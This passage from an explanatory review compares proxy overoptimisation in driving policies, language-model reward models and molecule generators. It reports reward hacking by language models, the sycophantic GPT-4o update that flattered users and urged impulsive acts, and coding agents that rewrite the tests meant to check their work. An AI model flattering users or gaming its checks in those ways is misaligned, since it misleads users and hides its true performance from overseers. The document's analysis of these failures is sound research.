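Under the aggressive profile, enforcing the limits raised the number of collisions from 48 to 165 out of 10,000 vehicles and nearly tripled the number of vehicles leaving the road. These two outcomes account for about three quarters of the missed goals, and the differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. Rothenhäusler et al. are therefore generous in saying that the limits reduce performance only slightly, a claim they base on goal completion falling by less than two percentage points. Under the normal profile, which is closer to what seated passengers find comfortable, the collision rate was almost five times the original, and many more cars ran out of time.

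The implications for a real car are less clear. Some of the original policy's evasions may have been physically impossible. Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that PufferDrive's cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, and added a limit on tyre grip. A collision rate of 0.48 percent may therefore be too low a baseline. But the comfort limits are well within what a car can physically do, so they also rule out some emergency stops that real brakes could deliver. Comparing the limited policy with an unlimited one that had realistic grip would help separate the two effects.

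The test also applied the limits to every vehicle, so the other cars could not swerve out of the way either. A single limited car among human drivers might do better or worse. Longer training might also help, since Cornelisse and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps.

Grid collapse seems to explain little of the increase in collisions. Under the aggressive profile, the collision rate was only 0.03 percentage points lower with the recalculated grid than with the clipped one, about the variation between seeds. Under the normal profile, the recalculated grid led to more collisions. It more clearly helped keep cars on the road. Most of the extra collisions probably come from the limits themselves or from the difficulty of learning to drive within them.

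The limits did not make the cars gentle either. With the recalculated grid, the policy spent about 74 percent of its steps in the aggressive band for lengthwise acceleration, above the normal limit but below the aggressive one, and roughly half its steps in the aggressive bands for jerk. Rothenhäusler et al. reasonably present this as evidence that the limits don't make the policy timid, but a passenger would be accelerating or braking unusually hard for about three quarters of the ride. The NAVSIM planner that Zhu and colleagues measured typically stayed far below its limits, perhaps because it had first learned to imitate people. The PufferDrive policy had no human driving to imitate, and its reward did not distinguish between permitted actions by comfort.

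### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Published driving rewards have often left comfort out. In 2021 Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, asking the papers' authors for missing details. By their admittedly subjective count, all ten rewards omitted at least one of eight things that matter in driving, such as passenger experience, fuel use or obeying the law. They warned that a reward for progress that ignores passengers may produce high acceleration and jerk, as later happened in PufferDrive. In the preprint they treated a missing attribute only as a warning sign, but in the 2023 journal version they counted it as a flaw.

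Another of their eight checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Staying parked is plainly better, but seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash the higher total. For example, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 200-metre trip, crashing halfway earns about 100 points and staying parked earns none.

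A reward can pass that check and still tolerate far too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate the probability *p* of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

*p* × (total for arriving) + (1 − *p*) × (total for crashing) = total for staying parked

The reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a car that crashes on half its trips and reaches the goal on the rest averages 0, the same as a parked car. Their trained policies crashed far less often than that, because arriving safely earns more. But if a policy could not drive safely, the reward would still favour setting off over staying parked, as long as the car reached the goal more often than it crashed.

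Even the strictest of the nine rewards in the 2021 review would allow a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. A possible defence of such weak penalties is that a severe one would teach a policy to stay parked if it still drove badly. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

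All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted their reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. This probably catches obvious failures, such as a car that circles to collect progress points, but it is less likely to catch a rough ride, because jolts are hard to see in a simulator that shows cars from above. Rothenhäusler et al. built a tool that makes such problems visible by plotting each car's acceleration and jerk against the comfort limits.

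Later work suggests the field has been slow to change. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) identified nine publications whose rewards left out comfort entirely. Others penalised acceleration, jerk or sharp steering, but none covered every aspect of comfort the reviewers considered relevant. They also found the 2021 checks hard to apply by hand, because nobody can inspect complex traffic for every behaviour a reward might encourage by mistake. They called for automatic validation but found no framework that provided it. Some omissions are deliberate, however, as when Cornelisse and colleagues kept their reward minimal so that any human-like behaviour would come from the human data.

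### Penalising discomfort or forbidding it

A designer who includes comfort can subtract points for harsh motion instead of forbidding it. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars 0.25 points for each waypoint and subtracted up to 0.01 for every tenth of a second in which acceleration exceeded 3 m/s². The collision penalty was up to 1 + 0.1*v*. They varied these penalties during training to produce a mixture of drivers, and tested the policies with the penalties at their maximum. At those values, and ignoring discounting, one waypoint offsets the penalty for 2.5 seconds of harsh acceleration, and avoiding a collision at 10 m/s offsets the penalty for 20 seconds. Most passengers would accept 20 seconds of harsh acceleration to avoid a collision, but it is more doubtful that they would accept 2.5 seconds of it to reach one more waypoint.

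The penalty also has a gap, because only the strongest acceleration available to the policy exceeds 3 m/s². A car could switch from braking at 2.67 m/s² to accelerating at 2.67 m/s² in a single step, with a jerk of about 53 m/s³, without penalty. The paper does not report whether any car did this, but its cars did exploit a similar gap at traffic lights. The simulator penalised them for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. They did this in about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations inspected.

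It is also hard to choose the size of a penalty. When Sisask and colleagues varied the penalty for leaving the road, cars with very low penalties left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. Doubling a comfort penalty could likewise change the ride a great deal or hardly at all.

Rothenhäusler et al. prefer a hard limit to a penalty because a policy with a penalty will exceed the limit whenever the gain is large enough. Sometimes it should, because when the vehicle ahead stops short, a hard limit on braking puts comfort before avoiding the crash. The researchers answer that the aggressive profile allows the full range a human driver would use, and that an operator can choose a looser one. But a looser limit also applies on quiet roads, and their own policy used the harsh part of its range most of the time.

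They describe limits and penalties as complementary: the limit rules out extreme motion, and the penalty favours a gentler ride within that limit. Their experiments did not test the two together. The combination would need testing in unfamiliar traffic, because *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found a larger gap between collision rates in traffic made up of copies of the same policy and in rule-based traffic when the reward included comfort and lane alignment. Both terms changed together, so the comfort term may not be responsible.

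Ranking the objectives would avoid putting comfort above safety. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system that ranks lane choice, safety, traffic rules and comfort in that order, each with its own threshold. Such a car can brake gently in ordinary traffic and hard when safety requires it. However, engineers have to tune the thresholds by hand, and the method cannot treat two objectives as equally important.

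Human driving data can also discourage harsh driving without any formula for comfort. Cornelisse and colleagues penalised their policy for departing from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among recorded human traffic, the policy drove more slowly and left larger gaps. The share of trips in which it caused a collision fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent, but the share in which it left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. They did not measure passenger comfort, and the passengers in Basu and colleagues' simulator wanted a more defensive ride than their own driving.

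## Language models optimised against learned human preferences

Researchers have measured the effects of optimising a learned score far more thoroughly in language models than in cars, because answers cost less to produce than rides and people can judge them at a desk. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, just as nobody has one for a comfortable ride, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

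### From choices to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the choices. It is a language model with an extra layer that reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number, *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

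P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If summaries A and B have equal scores, the reward model assigns a 50 percent probability that a labeller will prefer A. The probability is 73 percent if A leads by one point and 95 percent if it leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the summary the labeller chose. If A leads by one point and the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores closer together or reverses them.

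This is the same logistic formula as in the comfort classifier, but it uses the difference between two scores instead of one trajectory's score. Passengers could supply the data by riding through the same bend twice and choosing the better ride. A passenger who rates everything "very comfortable" would still have to choose. But nobody could tell from the choices whether either ride was comfortable, because adding ten points to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

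A reward model, like a comfort classifier trained on several passengers, compresses people's differing judgements into one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this compression as a main source of exploitable errors. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, two researchers judging the same pair of summaries agreed only 73 percent of the time.

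### Two ways to optimise the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A planner does the same thing when it scores a set of generated trajectories and drives the highest-scoring one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 sampling beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web.

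Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. Engineers do something similar to this training when they adjust a planner until its trajectories score well.

KL divergence measures that movement. For each answer the optimised model gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become than it was under the original model, then average over answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-*n* the usual formula is

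KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model's output distribution is about 1.4 nats with 10 samples, 5.9 with 1,000 and 10.0 with 60,000. Large increases in the number of samples therefore move the distribution only a little further, while reinforcement learning can move it much further.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Optimising against the reward model helped at first. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered the preference rate by only about five percentage points.

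To test how far they could optimise against their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of language models against an earlier version of it, from lightly to heavily optimised. Labellers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and the summaries eventually became worse. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

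One of the overoptimised models had a KL divergence of 250. Best-of-*n* would need around 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach the same divergence, so it could not in practice have produced those summaries.

Tests of the later reward models found weaknesses that an optimiser could exploit and that average accuracy would have hidden. When labellers made small improvements to a summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8 percent of the time, close to the 84.1 percent for a separate group of people. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time, against 76.4 percent for people. It also scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4 percent of the time, while the smaller reward model, generally the less accurate of the two, did so 84.6 percent of the time.

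ROUGE, a standard hand-written formula that scores a summary's overlap with a reference text, did worse than the learned reward model. When the researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in about 57 percent of comparisons between ordinary summaries, but in only about 50 percent, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. This is some reason to prefer a learned comfort classifier to a formula based on jerk, even though a planner can exploit both.

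### Replacing the judges with a model

Mapping this rise and fall in detail with human judgements is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

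They then optimised language models against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They set the average gold score of the original language model's answers to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In each formula, α governs the initial gain and β governs how strongly overoptimisation lowers the score. Their values depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory, and they doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

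The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, where the gold score is α²/(4β) = 1, or one standard deviation above the original model's average.

| Samples (*n*) | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
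| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.81 |

The first ten samples bring nearly three quarters of the possible gain. Past the peak, the answers get worse so slowly that the program would have to draw about 200 billion samples before they were no better than the original model's. With these values, a team using best-of-*n* might never notice any overoptimisation. A weaker proxy would have a lower and earlier peak, and other search methods can go much further past the peak.

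Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the score mainly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation produces answers, such as very long ones, unlike those the proxy learned from. The random errors described earlier cannot explain the fall, because with those alone true quality still rises with the proxy score. The extremal explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it separately.

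### Different routes to the same score

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimisation. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, and its answers would not be equivalent to those from reinforcement learning.

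KL divergence measures every change in behaviour, including changes that don't affect quality. A language model that started writing "big" instead of "large" would diverge from the original without becoming better or worse. Likewise, a car that always drove ten centimetres further left might have a large KL divergence from its earlier behaviour but feel no different to passengers. A limit in nats set for one kind of planner is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another.

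The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores, but its gold score rose higher before falling.

### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. For best-of-*n*, both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep α the same for every proxy and let only β fall as size increased. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so small changes in β have a large effect on the peak. If α/β starts at 3, lowering β by a tenth nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the gold score there by about a quarter.

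More training data also helped, though the improvement did not follow such a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The 2,000 figure may not apply to comfort, which may be easier to predict than the quality of an answer to any instruction. It is more troubling for comfort researchers that repetition did not help, because they tend to have few passengers and sometimes repeat their rare examples of discomfort.

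Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on test data would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this. If this were true, engineers could use test loss to compare the robustness of comfort classifiers without optimising a planner against each one. They would still need to optimise against at least one to learn the point at which further optimisation starts to reduce passengers' actual comfort.

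Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It wrote better answers initially and gained less from optimisation, but both models peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for a model able to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe behaviour of that kind in later systems, including coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

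### The gold model is a proxy too

The gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, so it was only another proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a small proxy selected the best of *n* answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
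| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored a tornado above the right answer, and the gold model correctly ranked them the other way round. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's measure, the search that ended at the pothole had improved the answer.

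The average curves are much smoother than this single question suggests, but they measure only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data. In the terms used earlier for comfort, this is the gap between score and rating, with no gap assumed between rating and comfort. Gao and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their study. They also note that reward models may share errors. All of theirs used the GPT-3 architecture, so the proxy and the gold model may sometimes have overrated the same answers, and human judges might have seen quality fall sooner.

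### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The judge was again a model, GPT-4, rather than a person. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Training a planner directly on passengers' choices, without a comfort classifier, would therefore not avoid the problem.

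Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Their theory starts with a simplified world in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, and only a fraction *p* of them suit any given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so the most that anyone can do with them is pick the best of about 2*pM*. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly, which gives

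average gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*))

If the optimised model may move at most *K* nats from the original, there is also a ceiling of σ√(2*K*), and the lower of the two applies. With 50,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, the data ceiling is 3.7σ, and ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.3σ.

The researchers then ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1 percent.

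The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 percent, and it fitted slightly better than √(log *M*) for the smallest proxy when the researchers added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better. The curve fits from as few as 600 comparisons, so the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues saw may have been specific to their older models.

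Aouad and colleagues' upper bound limits the gain but does not describe the decline after the peak. They also approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed pool, rather than training a language model with it. This method cannot produce the strange outputs that appear hundreds of nats from the original model. They list human judges and actual training as further work.

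For passenger comfort, the result suggests that a company could spend heavily on extra rated rides and gain little. But the formula assumes that each answer's quality is independent, which is a poor fit for trajectories. A passenger's opinion of one way of taking a bend also tells the company about many similar ways, so rated rides may help more than the formula implies.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

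In the experiments with a gold model, the gold score was the true score by definition. OpenAI had no such measure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattering or agreeable answers. By OpenAI's account, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

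OpenAI published two explanations of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on May 2, was longer.

That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, whose relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers.

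Adding a useful signal to training can do harm. In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.5 from predicted user feedback, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone. If training adds predicted user feedback with a weight of *w*, the flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*, or *w* > 0.5. Neither signal has become less accurate, and the feedback signal may even predict the user's clicks perfectly.

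The update combined the thumbs signal with other changes, including changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no weights and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. It also published no curve like Stiennon and colleagues', so the case doesn't show that the model had passed a peak.

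Before release, automated evaluations showed no serious problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally, but none of its deployment tests measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

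The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well both in training and in the trial. A robotaxi company would make the same mistake if it trained a planner on riders' post-trip star ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether the planner was ready. If riders gave five stars for arriving early, a planner that hurried would score well in both training and evaluation.

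OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to test for sycophancy before release and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes make it more likely that someone notices a flattering model before release. The earlier statement went further and promised to change how feedback is collected and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.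 That would help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but a person flattered by a chatbot into a bad decision may remain satisfied with that decision for a long time.

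## Molecules designed to satisfy an activity classifier

Drug designers can make a molecule and test in a laboratory whether it works, which is a better check than star ratings or thumbs-up clicks. Because this is slow and expensive, they often search with a classifier first. They train it on compounds already tested to predict the probability that a new molecule is active, meaning that it acts on a chosen protein. A program called a generator then proposes molecules and keeps changing them to raise that probability.

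This is nearly the same arrangement as a planner with a comfort classifier, with tested compounds in place of rated rides and the generator in place of the planner. The labels also lose information in the same way. In one widely used dataset, a compound counts as active if it halves the protein's activity at a concentration below 10 nanomoles per litre, so a compound that just misses the cut-off gets the same label as one that has no effect.

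### One score to optimise and two to compare

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues examined whether generators find active molecules or merely molecules that one classifier overrates. They used data on three proteins: EGFR (which some cancer drugs block), JAK2 (an enzyme) and DRD2 (a dopamine receptor). For each protein, they randomly split the tested molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active ones. They then trained three classifiers with the same design.

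| Score | Training data | Difference from the optimised classifier | Does the generator use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation score | First half | None | Yes |
| Model control score | First half | Random seed | No |
| Data control score | Second half | Training molecules | No |

Each classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. A molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active. The input was a fingerprint, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries recording which small groups of atoms the molecule contains.

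The datasets were small. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so each EGFR classifier was trained on only about 20 active molecules. The DRD2 dataset had 59 active molecules out of 842, and the JAK2 dataset had 140 out of 667.

Renz and colleagues ran three generators ten times each per protein, and each generator searched for high scores in a different way. A genetic algorithm altered and recombined molecules and kept the highest-scoring ones. A neural network generated molecules as strings of text and was repeatedly trained on its own highest-scoring results. A particle swarm moved many points through a numerical space in which each point corresponds to a molecule.

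The control scores lagged well behind the optimisation scores, and sometimes fell while the optimisation score was still rising. If high optimisation scores reflected real activity, the control scores should have risen with them. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the study, the data control score fell further behind than the model control score. This suggests that more of the error came from the particular training molecules than from the random seed. The designed molecules also came to resemble the active molecules in the first half of the data more than those in the second. Many contained groups that a chemist would reject, such as nitrogen–fluorine bonds.

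Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases specific to one model and its training data. They suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

### Classifiers that disagreed from the start

That conclusion assumes the three classifiers would have agreed about ordinary molecules. They had similar overall accuracy, but two classifiers can be equally accurate and still give their highest scores to different molecules.

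Selection alone can then produce a gap between two classifiers' scores, even when the planner only chooses among ordinary trajectories. In the earlier bell-curve example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 trajectories had an expected score of 4.58, half of it comfort and half error. Suppose a second classifier's errors are the same size but independent of the first's. The planner did not select for those errors, so they average zero for the chosen trajectory, and the second classifier's expected score is 2.29.

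Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested for such a gap. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, divided the rest as Renz and colleagues had, and compared the classifiers on the tenth they had set aside. For EGFR that was only about 84 molecules, so they enlarged the sample tenfold by adding close chemical relatives. They did not need to know whether the relatives were active, because the test compares the classifiers only with each other.

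The optimisation and data control scores already disagreed on these ordinary molecules. The average difference grew with the optimisation score and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. A generator that only produced more molecules like these would show a large gap between the two scores. For EGFR and DRD2, the top-scoring ordinary molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second, as the designed molecules had.

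The researchers then estimated how low the control scores would be during a search from this initial disagreement alone. They divided the optimisation scores into 25 ranges. For each score a generator reached, they drew ten control scores from ordinary molecules in the same range and calculated the interval that contained 95 percent of the draws. The observed control scores did not fall below this interval.

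Finally, they repeated the searches with classifiers that agreed from the start. In one test they used a different protein, ALDH1, and split 64 pairs of very similar molecules so that each half of the data got one molecule from every pair. In the other they kept the JAK2 data but changed the random forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three molecules at the end of every branch instead of one. The three-molecule minimum makes it harder for a tree to learn from a single odd molecule. In both tests the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout the search.

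### What remains of the original claim

Langevin and colleagues claim that the initial disagreement may explain the whole gap and, more strongly, that exploitation of the optimised classifier does not explain it. Their interval test supports only the first claim, because it compares a generator's average control score with an interval for individual molecules. If ordinary molecules in some range had control scores from 0.05 to 0.45, averaging 0.25, designed molecules averaging 0.10 would pass the test despite scoring much lower on average. The test also has no data for scores that no ordinary molecule reached, which for EGFR means anything above 0.6.

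The repeated searches are better evidence, but they changed two things at once. Renz and colleagues started their generators from a random sample of a large chemical database, while Langevin and colleagues started theirs from held-out molecules from the same population as the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from starting with molecules similar to the training data. Langevin and colleagues consider this the proper way to run a generator and list it as a condition for good results.

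The dispute is about what causes the gap, but a molecule with an optimisation score of 0.6 and a control score of 0.2 is a doubtful candidate whether or not optimisation steered the generator towards the classifier's error. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge this. When several equally accurate models favour different molecules, the choice of model to optimise determines which molecules the search produces.

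Even when the scores agreed, the molecules could still be poor. In the repeated searches, the text-writing network produced molecules that look nothing like drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues conclude that score gaps and poor chemistry are largely separate problems.

### A control classifier for comfort

Engineers could apply the same method to rides. They would divide the passengers into two groups, train one comfort classifier on each group's ratings, and let the planner use only one of them, keeping the other as a control. Before starting the planner, they would run both classifiers on ordinary rides that neither had trained on and record how far they disagree at each level of the optimised score. A single correlation over all rides would not be enough, because the planner chooses from the top of the range,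 where the disagreement may be worst.

Suppose the control averages 0.80 on ordinary rides that the optimised classifier scores between 0.90 and 0.95. If the planner's chosen trajectories in the same band also average about 0.80 on the control, the search has not added to the classifier's usual overrating. The optimised classifier still overrates rides at the top of its range and probably needs more data or a simpler model. If the planner's trajectories average 0.50, they have a problem that ordinary rides with the same score do not. Without the baseline from ordinary rides, engineers who saw a drop from 0.93 to 0.80 might blame the planner for a fault in the classifier.

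The baseline is easy to obtain because it needs only trajectories, not ratings, and companies have recorded a great deal of ordinary driving. The control splits the rated data between two classifiers, which leaves each with less to learn from. The Siemens proving-ground experiment had 32 passengers, so each classifier would learn from 16. Langevin and colleagues raise the same objection to holding back molecules when data are scarce, because the classifier used for optimisation gets worse.

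Two groups of passengers may also have different tastes, in which case some of the disagreement between their classifiers would not be error. The baseline partly accounts for this because the difference in taste affects ordinary rides too. An easier control would be a classifier trained on the same ratings with a different random seed. This would avoid both problems but miss every error that comes from the ratings.

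### Errors that both classifiers share

A control classifier can reveal only errors that it does not share with the optimised one. In the bell-curve example, suppose a fraction *q* of the error variance is common to both classifiers and the rest is independent. When the optimised score is *m*, the control's expected score is (1 + *q*)*m*/2, while the expected comfort is still *m*/2. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 trajectories, this gives:

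| Shared fraction of error variance | Optimised score | Expected control score | Expected comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The control classifier estimates the passenger's comfort accurately on average if its errors are fully independent of the other classifier's. If the two classifiers share all their errors, their scores match because both overrate the ride by the same amount.

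If both groups of passengers rated only 30-second clips, the slow sway on the patched road is a shared error, and recruiting more passengers for the control group would not help. The molecule classifiers had a similar limit. All three used the same kind of fingerprint and were trained only on activity, with no data on whether a chemist could make the molecule or whether it would fall apart.

This also weakens the ALDH1 result. Splitting very similar molecules between the two halves made the classifiers agree, but it also gave them almost the same training data, so they probably shared many of the same errors. The control was therefore less likely to reveal a mistake, much like the gold model in the language-model experiments.

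A check can easily overlap with the score it is meant to check. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a generator trained to propose stable new materials. The reward used a learned model of atomic energies to compare each proposed crystal with known materials. The benchmark used the same reference data and three such models, including the one in the reward. One version of the reward raised the benchmark result from 13.4 to 39.3 percent, but the paper cautions that the overlap affects how to read this gain. Only one check, a quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory, was not used in any reward.

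The same project also found exploits that a second energy model with the same reference data might not have revealed. The comparison was unreliable where the reference data contained few competing materials, so the researchers stopped giving reward there. Proposals in those regions then earned nothing but risked no penalty, and the generator drifted towards crystals made of a single element. The researchers had to penalise all such crystals.

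A control based on a different method is more likely to have different errors. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of generative drug design, gives the example of docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise them by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein but make the molecule a worse drug. The review recommends checking candidates with other methods, such as simulations of how the molecules move. For the sway, even a rough motion sickness dose calculated over the whole ride would be a better control than another classifier trained on short clips.

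### Laboratory tests and later studies

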